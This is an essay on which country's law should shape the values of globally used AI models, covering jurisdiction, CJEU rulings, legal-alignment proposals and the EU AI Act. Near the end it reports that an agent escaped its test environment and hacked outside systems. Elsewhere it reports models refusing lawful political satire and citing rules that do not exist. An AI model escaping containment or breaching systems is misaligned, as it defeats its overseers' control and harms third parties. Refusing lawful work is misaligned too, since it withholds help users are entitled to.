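# Whose law should set the values of an AI model used worldwide

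## How a state's law reaches a model used worldwide

A large language model is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Companies in the United States and China build most of the widely used models, and people in nearly every country use them. A model's values are the dispositions that determine what it says, refuses and favours when its instructions leave the matter open. National laws differ on what people may write, so the same request can be lawful for one user and criminal for another.

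A flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand is lawful in Britain, but Thailand's criminal code punishes insults to the king (lèse-majesté) with three to fifteen years in prison. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for such a flyer. The model replied that it could not produce content that criticises the king "or violates lèse-majesté laws" (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a similar result from the same study for Anthropic's Claude, which wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king.

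These refusals do not prove that anyone at Google or Anthropic wrote Thai law into a model. The Board also saw models cite rules that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. But someone's rules will still determine whether a model writes the flyer, and for whom.

### Where developers set a model's behaviour

Developers shape a model at four main points. The first is initial training on a vast body of text, where the model picks up the text's slant. If a government has influenced what is published in a language, its controls can pass into models built elsewhere. The Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes this risk for US-built systems. In later training, the developer rewards some answers over others, often by reference to a model specification, a written statement of how its models should behave (some developers call theirs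 a constitution). The finished model is then steered by a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or a business customer places ahead of the user's message. Finally, a filter, usually a separate program, screens requests or answers.

Law is already present at several of these points. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists statutes and court decisions in the training text, specifications that require compliance with applicable law, and filters whose hazard categories, such as defamation, follow legal categories. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

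A company can change the system prompt or the filter from one request to the next, according to where the user appears to be. But training shapes a single set of parameters, so a company that wants to train in different dispositions for Thailand and Britain has to train and maintain two versions of the model. Some national rules do seem to affect training. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) reports that Chinese models comply with China's content rules more than other models do, with a wider gap on the most ideological rules, and suggests that these "may be more tightly encoded" in development and later training. The caution is right, since a model's answers alone seldom reveal whether they result from training, the system prompt or a filter.

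### What international law allows

Lawyers separate a state's power to make a rule from its power to make the rule effective. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the standard terms from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for given people or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, for instance by fines, orders or blocking. (Jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority to apply law through courts, falls between them.)

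States usually justify a rule on grounds of territory, nationality or effects. Territory is the most common ground: a state may regulate the people, property and conduct within its borders, so Thailand may forbid a user in Bangkok from making the flyer. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the United States can claim authority over what Google does in Bangkok. The effects ground lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect" at home, in the words of the Restatement section that the online casebook publisher H2O reprints with *Chua Han Mow v. United States*.

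Jurisdiction based on effects causes most of the trouble online. Oxman (2007) points out in *Jurisdiction of States* that online material can affect every state at once, and that if each state suppresses what others permit, none can keep its own policy. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service mainly addressed Americans. US courts generally look for activity that targets the place where the court sits. Under the Paris court's approach, a developer in California might have to answer in Thailand for any flyer that people there could read, whereas under the American approach it would matter whether the developer had sought Thai customers.

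International law gives limited help when such claims conflict. The 2018 Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but Ryngaert regrets that it does not define the term further, because some territorial links are very weak. The 1987 edition also required states to act reasonably, which meant weighing the interests of other states, and treated this as a rule of international law. The 2018 edition treats it only as a principle for interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the practice to make it customary law, though he thinks that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still support it. Several states can therefore have a respectable claim to regulate the same answer from the same model, with no agreed way of ranking their claims.

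A state's power to enforce its law is much narrower. Oxman explains that a state may not perform a governmental act on another state's territory without that state's consent. Thai authorities can fine a developer that has an office or money in Thailand, and they can order local networks to block its service. If the developer has nothing in the country, they can do little beyond blocking the service and prosecuting users. An open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify, is even harder to reach because it may run only on a user's own computer.

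### Two European rulings from 2019

The problem arose with search engines before chatbots. EU law lets people ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages in results for their names. In 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove the links from all versions of its search engine worldwide whenever it granted such a request. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered geoblocking, which would hide the results from anyone who appeared to be searching from the requester's home country. The CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000. Google challenged the fine, and France's highest administrative court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

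In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU considered how far Google's duty to remove links from search results extended. EU law plainly applied to Google, whose French subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable. The court accepted that a link opened outside the EU can have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it, and that these effects would justify the EU legislature in requiring worldwide removal. But the legislature had not done so. Many other states do not recognise the right to have links removed, or take a different approach to it, and the EU had no procedure for working out the balance with them. Google therefore had to remove the links for searches throughout the EU, and to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from getting round the removal. The court added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national authority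 may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards.

Nine days later, the CJEU ruled on a defamation case, *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). A Facebook user had called Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leader of the Austrian Greens, a "corrupt oaf", and she wanted the post and equivalent ones removed. The court held that the EU's directive on electronic commerce allows a national court to order the removal of identical posts. The order may also cover equivalent posts if the message is essentially unchanged and the company can find them without independently assessing the content. It may apply worldwide, "within the framework of the relevant international law". Foo (2019), in *Facebook can be forced to remove illegal content worldwide*, reported that rights advocates feared authoritarian governments would use such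 orders to silence critics.

Accounts differ on how far Austria then used this permission. The Austrian Supreme Court's *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist*, a summary of its later ruling, notes that an appeal court had refused to confine the order to Austria and that Facebook did not raise the point again. Kettemann, Kraml and colleagues (2020), in Verfassungsblog's *No “Censor for the World”*, read the outcome more narrowly, because the original order named no territory, which in Austrian practice means Austria alone, and because the Supreme Court had earlier tacitly accepted geoblocking as compliance. In the 2020 ruling, the judges wrote that the question of worldwide effect could "remain open". Given that wording, the narrower reading looks right, and the case is weak authority for a court that wants to control speech everywhere. Kettemann and colleagues also stress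 that a court abroad can refuse to enforce a foreign order that offends its own public policy.

The EU has since written some restraint into statute. Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services, an order against illegal content must limit its territorial scope to what is "strictly necessary to achieve its objective" (text reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*). This restraint is limited. According to a recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints in *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, the Act does not itself regulate the territorial scope of orders or their enforcement across borders.

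### Why a model is harder to divide than a list of links

Google could vary its results by country because each link is a separate item. The national versions drew on a common index, and engineers could hide one link from users in France without affecting the others. A model writes a flyer only on request, using the same parameters it uses for a recipe or a business letter, and the wording changes with each request, so engineers have no finished flyer to hide.

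The Austrian kind of order fits no better. Facebook could search for near-copies of a known insult by automated means. A filter that has to catch every new criticism of a king must judge what each text means, and that comes close to the independent assessment that the CJEU was unwilling to require. (The ruling concerned companies that store other people's posts, and a court might well not extend the same protection to a developer whose own model wrote the words.)

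The model may also assume the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and freedom of expression, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator then recorded whose rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed. All seven models assumed Chinese rules more often when prompted in Mandarin, and more often applied US rules, compared countries or answered in general terms when prompted in English. When told to give a single answer, the models applied US rules to 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of the Mandarin ones. A Mandarin speaker who has moved from China to Toronto may therefore get advice based on Chinese law.

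The results of that study show that a developer cannot leave the matter to the model. None of the system prompts named a country, so the study did not test whether supplying the user's location would help. Even if it did, location would solve only part of the problem. If a company trains a model to comply with Thai law, a user in Leeds may get the same refusal as a user in Bangkok. If the company filters by location instead, the user in Bangkok can disguise her location, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filter.

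### Three candidates for the source of the rules

National legislation has the best claim to legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues argue that law in a democracy comes from public and accountable procedures, and that it has tested methods for weighing conflicting interests. Companies write their specifications with little public input or scrutiny. But several countries can claim authority over the same model. Thailand can do so because the model is used in its territory, and the United States because the developer is American. A large market's rules may also spread without any such claim, as EU rules do through the "Brussels effect". The argument from legitimacy also depends on how a law was made. Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies under the rule of law, and it is weakest where a law shields a ruler from criticism.

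Consulting people sampled from several countries would reach users whom no single legislature represents. A Nigerian user, for example, is affected by the decisions of American companies and European regulators but has no vote in California or Brussels. Researchers have already drawn principles for models from public deliberation and collected judgments from demographically varied groups, though Kolt and colleagues leave open how far companies will adopt such methods at scale. Participants in a consultation cannot compel a developer to follow their conclusions, or legalise a flyer that Thai law bans. Somebody also has to choose the countries and decide what happens when Thai and Danish majorities disagree about insulting kings. The company will probably make those choices unless the organisers bind themselves to rules in advance.

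Defaults that the developer adjusts for each country are the most practical of the three. The developer controls its own training, prompts and filters, and a local adjustment may keep a service available where the government would otherwise block it. In January 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, indicated in Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* that the company was open to adjusting answers for different users or countries, and said it would stay out of a market only in extreme cases. But outsiders may have no way to know what a company has adjusted or whom it consulted, as Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, complained in the same article.

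Commercial risk is likely to influence those choices. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies refer mostly to a few jurisdictions where companies face a higher risk if they break binding rules. Meta, for example, has separate AI terms of service for Brazil. Privacy terms are not a model's values, but companies are unlikely to give small states more attention when deciding what a model should refuse.

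### Law for the developer and law for the model

These proposals use law in two ways. Legal regulation binds people and companies. For example, a statute may require a developer to publish information, pay compensation or block a service. Legal alignment means designing an AI system to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt and colleagues stress the difference. A legally aligned model would not make fraudulent claims while marketing a product, even if fraud law does not apply to software. At present a model owes no legal duties, so any fine falls on a person or a company.

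If a Thai regulator ordered Google to stop Gemini from producing the flyer for users in Thailand, Google could comply by adding a filter, without changing the model's dispositions. A developer could also train its model to respect applicable law without being ordered to. The model would then need a connecting factor, such as the user's location or the developer's seat, to determine whose law applies to the request.

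## The proposal to train models to follow applicable law

A group of legal scholars and computer scientists wants developers to train models to respect the law, even when no regulator has ordered it. Kolt and colleagues, who survey the idea, say a model should follow the rules that would bind a person in its place. They call this a "lower bound", meaning that the model should at least meet the law's standards, though its developer may hold it to higher ones.

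Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that developers can also use law as a source of lessons. The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, could teach an assistant that books hotels not to pick a worse room because it earns the developer a higher commission. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, an article from 2025, make a narrower and stricter proposal. Their subject is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a skilled employee would. In high-stakes settings, above all in government, they want statutes to place duties directly on such agents and to require designs that refuse illegal orders. (Boeglin and O'Keefe both contributed to the survey by Kolt and colleagues, so the agreement between the three works is not independent.)

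### The argument from legitimacy

A model that does whatever its user wants will help a user commit fraud. The developer therefore has to build in limits that the user cannot remove, and today companies choose most of those limits themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google said it had not intended this, but many people concluded that the politics of its staff were shaping the product. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, a May 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, Boeglin makes the broader complaint that current strategies "mostly reflect the personal views of workers at leading AI companies".

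Many people usually have a say in the law. Kolt and colleagues point out that citizens of a democracy can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, and that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. A developer that adopts the resulting rules benefits from this consultation without having to run its own. O'Keefe and colleagues add that American legislation must be approved by different bodies with different electorates, so a statute normally has wide support. Unlike ethics, law also has recognised sources, and courts that can settle what they mean.

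All three works accept that law is imperfect, and Boeglin says it too often fails to represent everyone it affects. They claim only that law is a more legitimate basis for a model's limits than a company's own preferences.

That is persuasive for an American who uses an American model at home, but much less so for a foreign user, because legislators answer to their own voters. O'Keefe and colleagues write of the legitimacy that law has "in a republic", and a republic's procedures give authority over the people who can take part in them. A farmer in Kenya has no more say over an act of Congress than over a specification written at OpenAI, so for her the act lacks the consultation that was supposed to set law apart from company policy. She might still prefer the act because it is public and changes by known steps, but the same can be true of a dictatorship's statutes.

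Boeglin's partial answer is that developers could tune a model differently for each jurisdiction. He notes that some governments, including European ones, already want their own models because they doubt that American models will reflect their values. The Kenyan farmer would then get a model that follows Kenyan law, which she can vote to change. The argument then holds for a citizen at home whose request affects nobody abroad, but tuning by jurisdiction helps less with emigrants or text that crosses a border.

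In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) makes the related point that laws may not account for the transnational settings in which AI operates, and that legal regimes can conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues end their article with ten questions for further research, which include which laws an agent should have to follow but not which country's laws.

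### A Thai student in Berlin

Suppose a Thai student in Berlin asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about Thailand's king, which she will post for readers in Bangkok. A company in California built the model, which runs on servers in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list six connecting factors that could determine whose law the model should follow: where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the deployer (the business that offers the system to users), the user and the people affected are located.

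California and Ireland would almost certainly allow the poem. The First Amendment protects parody of public figures, as the US Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* in 1988. Ireland abolished criminal libel in its Defamation Act 2009, though a civil claim remains possible.

German law is less simple. Germany repealed its offence of insulting foreign heads of state from 2018, after Turkey had invoked it against the comedian Jan Böhmermann for a poem about President Erdoğan. The ordinary offence of insult remains, and in 2017 a Hamburg court barred Böhmermann from repeating most of the poem, largely because of its sexual content. Political satire would therefore probably be lawful in Germany, but might not be if it were lewd.

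Thai law forbids the poem. Section 112 of the criminal code, the lèse-majesté provision, has no exception for satire, and section 7 extends it to acts committed abroad.

| Connecting factor | Country it points to | Is the poem lawful there? |
|---|---|---|
| Place of operation | Ireland, if this means where the computing happens; Germany, if it means where the service reaches the user | Yes in Ireland; probably in Germany |
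| Servers | Ireland | Yes |
| Developer | United States | Yes |
| Deployer | United States, if the developer runs the chatbot itself; Thailand, if a Bangkok company does | Yes in the United States; no in Thailand |
| User | Germany | Probably, unless it is lewd |
| People affected | Thailand | No |

Some factors have a much better claim than others to decide which law applies, so counting the rows would not settle the question. The location of the servers has the weakest claim. A company can move its computing to another country for cheaper electricity, and neither the student nor her readers would notice. Using the developer's location would put users everywhere under American law, which is the hardest result to defend because users outside the United States have no vote on that law. If the deployer's location decided the matter, the answer would depend on which app the student happened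 to open.

The user's location is a better basis for deciding which law applies. Most people accept that they must obey the law of the place where they live, even if they cannot vote there. The student has no vote in German federal elections, but German courts protect her and German police have authority over her.

Thailand also has a real interest, since the poem is meant for readers there. But if every country with affected readers could forbid a text, no country could keep a freer policy of its own, as Oxman warned. It is also unclear who counts as affected, since the king may want the poem suppressed while readers in Bangkok may want to read it.

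Nationality, which is not on the list, would point back to Thailand. The student can vote only there, so the argument from legitimacy might favour Thai law, but Thai voters have found section 112 very hard to change. The Move Forward Party won the most seats in the 2023 election after promising to amend it, and in 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved the party because of that promise.

Kolt and colleagues suggest choosing between the factors by the established principles of conflict of laws, the rules that courts use when a dispute touches several countries. Courts developed those rules mainly for private disputes, such as contract and accident cases. They do not help much with section 112, because courts do not enforce each other's criminal law. A German judge could not convict the student under the Thai code, but a Thai judge could still convict her even though the poem was lawful in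 Berlin. A model that refused to write the poem in Berlin because of Thai law would give that law more weight than German courts do.

Asking what law would bind a person in the model's place does not help either, because the answer depends on where that person is. A ghostwriter could write the poem in Dublin without breaking Irish law, but would risk prison for writing it in Bangkok.

As Kolt and colleagues note, the answer may also depend on what the model does. Drafting a poem for someone in Berlin has a weaker link to Thailand than posting it on a Thai forum, which an AI agent could do by itself. The model could also take Thai law into account without refusing, by writing the poem and warning the student that she may face prosecution when she goes home.

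### Who chooses the law, and with what tools

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine the relevant jurisdiction. Legislators can decide only for their own country, and other countries may decide differently. Courts usually rule long after the event, whereas a model has to answer within seconds. Users would tend to pick the most permissive law, as the student would surely pick California's. In practice, that leaves the choice to the developer, whose discretion the proposal aims to reduce. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see which jurisdiction and body of law a developer has told its model to follow. This would let people criticise the choice, though it would not make it democratic.

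The proposal also includes tools for identifying and applying the relevant law. To establish the facts, a system could use geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name a jurisdiction. To find the law, it could consult regularly updated databases, sorted by jurisdiction, while it prepares its answer. Rules in the system prompt would determine which law it applies. When a law changes, a company can update a database or a prompt quickly, and usually at lower cost than retraining the model.

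Geolocation would place the student in Germany unless she disguised her location. Her account might have a Thai phone number. The terms of service, which the company drafted, might name Irish or Californian law. Only her request would indicate that she was writing for readers in Bangkok, and she could leave that out.

The database would need section 7 of the Thai code as well as section 112, or the model might wrongly treat the offence as applying only within Thailand. With all this in place, the system could have everyone's location and each country's law, but the company would still have to write a rule on whether the student's location outweighs that of her readers.

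It is also uncertain how well models identify the applicable law. Kolt and colleagues consider tests of this ability critical but report none. Several of the benchmarks they cite fix the law in advance, for instance by measuring compliance with the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, describes dependence on jurisdiction as an inherent limitation of many legal evaluations.

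The workshop report also describes rapid progress in legal skill. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored no higher than a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3 received several A+ grades in spring 2025. But an exam in contract or criminal law normally makes clear whose law to apply, so a high grade is weak evidence that a model could work out whose law applies to the student in Berlin.

The closest evidence is the study by Wang and Suresh, in which models often went by the language of the prompt when nobody named a country. That study covered only English and Mandarin. If the same happens in Thai, the student could change which law the model assumes by switching languages, even though her legal position would stay the same. A useful test would vary the user's location, language, nationality and audience one at a time, and compare the model's choice of law with that of lawyers from the countries involved.

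### Unjust laws

A model that follows applicable law will sometimes follow bad law. Kolt and colleagues are clear that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral but reflect existing inequalities, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority too weak to challenge it democratically.

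Boeglin replies that if a law is bad, the remedy is to reform it for everyone. He sees no reason why the law's flaws should lead people to give AI different rules from the ones they impose on themselves. He adds that any other set of norms would have its own problems, including a weaker claim to legitimacy.

This is a good reply where people can campaign for reform, but not where the law in question restricts the campaign. A model that declines to write satire or flyers about the Thai king withholds help from people trying to change section 112. It may also refuse millions of users at once, which no single printer or publisher could do.

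Boeglin is concerned that a model might absorb the values of countries that embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex. In the interview he says that a developer could reasonably decline to align its models with the laws of a country whose values it rejects, and compares this to technology companies that refuse to offer their products in particular countries.

The comparison fits a developer that stays out of Thailand. Thai users would then lose access to the model for recipes and homework as well as satire. A developer could instead serve Thai users and ignore section 112, but it would risk fines or blocking, and its users might face prosecution for what the model wrote.

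In both cases the company has judged a country's law unacceptable. It may well be right, and it would be worse if no one could refuse an atrocious law. But the judgment comes from the same staff whose personal views legal alignment was supposed to replace. Deciding which laws deserve to be followed requires a standard outside national law, and Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as one candidate.

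### Where the law is silent

Most of what a chatbot writes breaks no law anywhere. Kolt and colleagues accept that law often does not address important moral questions and covers only a small part of a community's values, so they treat it as a minimum. German law may permit the student's poem, but it does not determine how harsh the poem should be or whether the model should mention that many Thais revere their king. Free countries leave such matters open partly on purpose. Boeglin notes that hate speech is generally legal in the United States, but that a developer may still commit to preventing its model from producing it.

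Boeglin describes several ways to fill gaps in the law. A model could extend the principles behind existing laws to cases they do not cover, or it could fall back on an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, though no such theory is generally accepted. It could also defer to the person it works for, as human agents often defer to their clients on ethical questions the law leaves open. Boeglin thinks these gaps would be a strong objection to the proposal if AI systems acted independently, but he expects most systems to act on someone's behalf.

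Deference works well for the poem, because the student knows what she wants to say, but badly if she asks whether section 112 is a fair law. She then wants an assessment independent of her own, and no statute supplies one. The developer still has to decide whether the model should give an opinion, set out several views or decline to answer. The argument from legitimacy therefore helps more in deciding what a model should refuse than in deciding what it should say or favour, which is also part of its values.

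### Obeying some laws and not others

If a model may set aside unjust laws, it needs some way of deciding which laws to follow. Kolt and colleagues warn that this discretion could make the law less certain and less equal in its application, and could in time erode the rule of law. Complete obedience has drawbacks too. They give the example of a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit even in a medical emergency, and note that some lawbreaking, such as civil disobedience, can be morally desirable. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar worry about data protection. Automated monitoring could lead to rules that regulators seldom enforce being applied more aggressively than legislators intended.

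Boeglin proposes letting the law guide a model without requiring it to obey every provision. The model could focus on avoiding serious breaches of laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that authorities regularly enforce. Within one country, this is roughly how a sensible person treats a legal code too large to follow perfectly.

Ranking laws by penalty and enforcement has an awkward result across countries, because the model would give most weight to the speech laws of the states that punish speech most severely. Thailand's Section 112, which bans insulting the monarchy, would rank near the top because it carries a long prison sentence and prosecutors use it regularly. An old insult law that a more liberal state has stopped enforcing would drop out.

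The model also has to interpret whichever laws it follows. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores improper influences such as the chance of bribing a judge. A model that interpreted section 112 this way would follow the Thai courts' view of the offence.

Hernandez Delgado sees a problem with any method of interpretation. A system that follows only the letter of the law may get around its purpose, while one that follows the purpose needs the kind of moral and social judgment that law was supposed to make unnecessary. The workshop report accepts that designers must decide explicitly how the model should interpret law. Even if the model applies Thai law, that decision could determine whether the student gets her poem. A gentle satire might be allowed under a narrow reading of the ban on defaming, insulting or threatening the king,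 but this is less likely under a reading based on the aim of protecting the monarchy.

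## The EU AI Act and its effects outside Europe

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and one of the first binding laws specifically on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages until 2028. When the member governments adopted it, they said it could set a global standard. Most leading developers have their headquarters outside the EU, so the Act affects foreign companies. It could also affect people outside Europe. A student in Nairobi might find her chatbot changed because its developer follows the Act everywhere, or because Kenya's parliament has copied it.

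### Whom the Act reaches

The Act distinguishes a model from the products built on it. A model that can do many tasks, such as Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose AI model. A chatbot or hiring tool that uses the model is an AI system. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider, and a business or public body that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

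Article 2 of the EU AI Act, reproduced as amended in 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the Act's territorial scope. The Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU.

A recruitment agency in Nairobi that uses an AI system to rank job applicants for a German employer falls under the Act, because the employer uses the ranking in Germany. If the employer is Kenyan, the agency has no obligations under the Act, although the developer of the underlying model still does if it also sells the model in Europe. A recital adds that the output should be intended for use in the EU, so a Kenyan newspaper should not come under the Act merely because someone in Munich reads an article it wrote with AI.

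The Act's formal reach is long but fairly conventional, because all these connecting factors are territorial. The developer's nationality and the location of its servers make no difference, and the Act does not require anyone to treat users in Kenya as if they were in Germany.

The Act also has wide exemptions. It does not apply to military systems or to research and testing before a model's release, and it places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Thai student in Berlin would have no duties under the Act for her satirical poem. Systems released under open-source licences are mostly exempt too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

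### What the Act requires of a general-purpose model

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation. A provider based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative inside it for regulators to contact.

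The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". As adopted, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, sets out one way to meet the duties for general-purpose models. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers may comply in another way.

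None of these duties concerns a model's political opinions or its willingness to insult a king. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes closest to governing what a model says. The Code's safety chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer might respond by training its model to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, but the developer chooses the measure and decides exactly where the refusals begin.

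A few other provisions deal with output directly. Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in seriously harmful ways. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, put machine-readable marks in generated content and label deepfakes, as Gao (2026) explains to readers of the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Marking a piece of content, such as a protest flyer, does not change what it says.

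*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added two bans that do restrict content. One covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended to produce such material, its provider breaks the ban only if that output is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate.

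*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use. It found that the Act extensively covered only state surveillance and oppression. The Act partly covered disinformation, abusive content, fraud and cyberattacks, and barely covered the other four, including biological weapons. The analysis predates the new bans, which address its complaint about intimate images and child abuse material. Legislators left most of the gaps on purpose, because other laws already dealt with the conduct. Germany's criminal code, for instance, bans Holocaust denial whether or not the speaker used AI. A developer that applied the AI Act to all its users would therefore extend very little of Europe's speech law to users elsewhere.

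### Dates and enforcement

The July 2026 amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including manipulation and social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over providers of these models; transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
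| Marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

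The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

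The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Euronews first reported the EU investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including where in the EU the incidents had done damage.

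By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during a laboratory's own tests, since Article 2 exempts testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

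The AI Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. They give developers a reason to contain their agents better, but little reason to change what a chatbot says about politics.

### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow an EU rule in other markets for commercial reasons, and de jure when other legislatures copy the rule. The best-known example is the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) recounts how companies such as Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide and how it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

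Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot escape the rules by moving, and products that companies cannot easily divide between markets. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) applied these conditions to the AI Act shortly before its adoption and expected it to have a limited effect outside Europe.

The EU easily meets the market size condition. It has about 450 million people, many of whom can afford AI services, and its companies and governments are large customers too. A developer with few European users could do without them, but OpenAI or Google would lose a lot of business.

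The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. Almada and Radu thought the EU had this capacity because it had recruited AI experts and had decades of experience with product safety. The record since then is mixed. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Gao also reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority to contact. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

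To spread abroad, a rule must also be stricter than other countries' rules, so that a product that satisfies the EU satisfies everyone else. The Act is strict on powerful general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and Almada and Radu thought it most likely to spread in those areas. It is less strict on speech than some other countries' laws, so a developer that complied with it would still have to deal separately with the rules enforced by censors in Beijing and prosecutors in Bangkok. Any restrictive speech norms that spread through a model will therefore come from somewhere other than the Act.

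The condition of inelastic targets holds fairly well. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters from Paris to Dubai, because the Act applies according to where the company sells and where people use the output. It would have to leave the EU market. Almada and Radu point out that providers have some discretion under the Act, since they may declare that a system is not high-risk after all. Providers of general-purpose models have less discretion, because a threshold or a Commission decision determines whether their model carries systemic risk.

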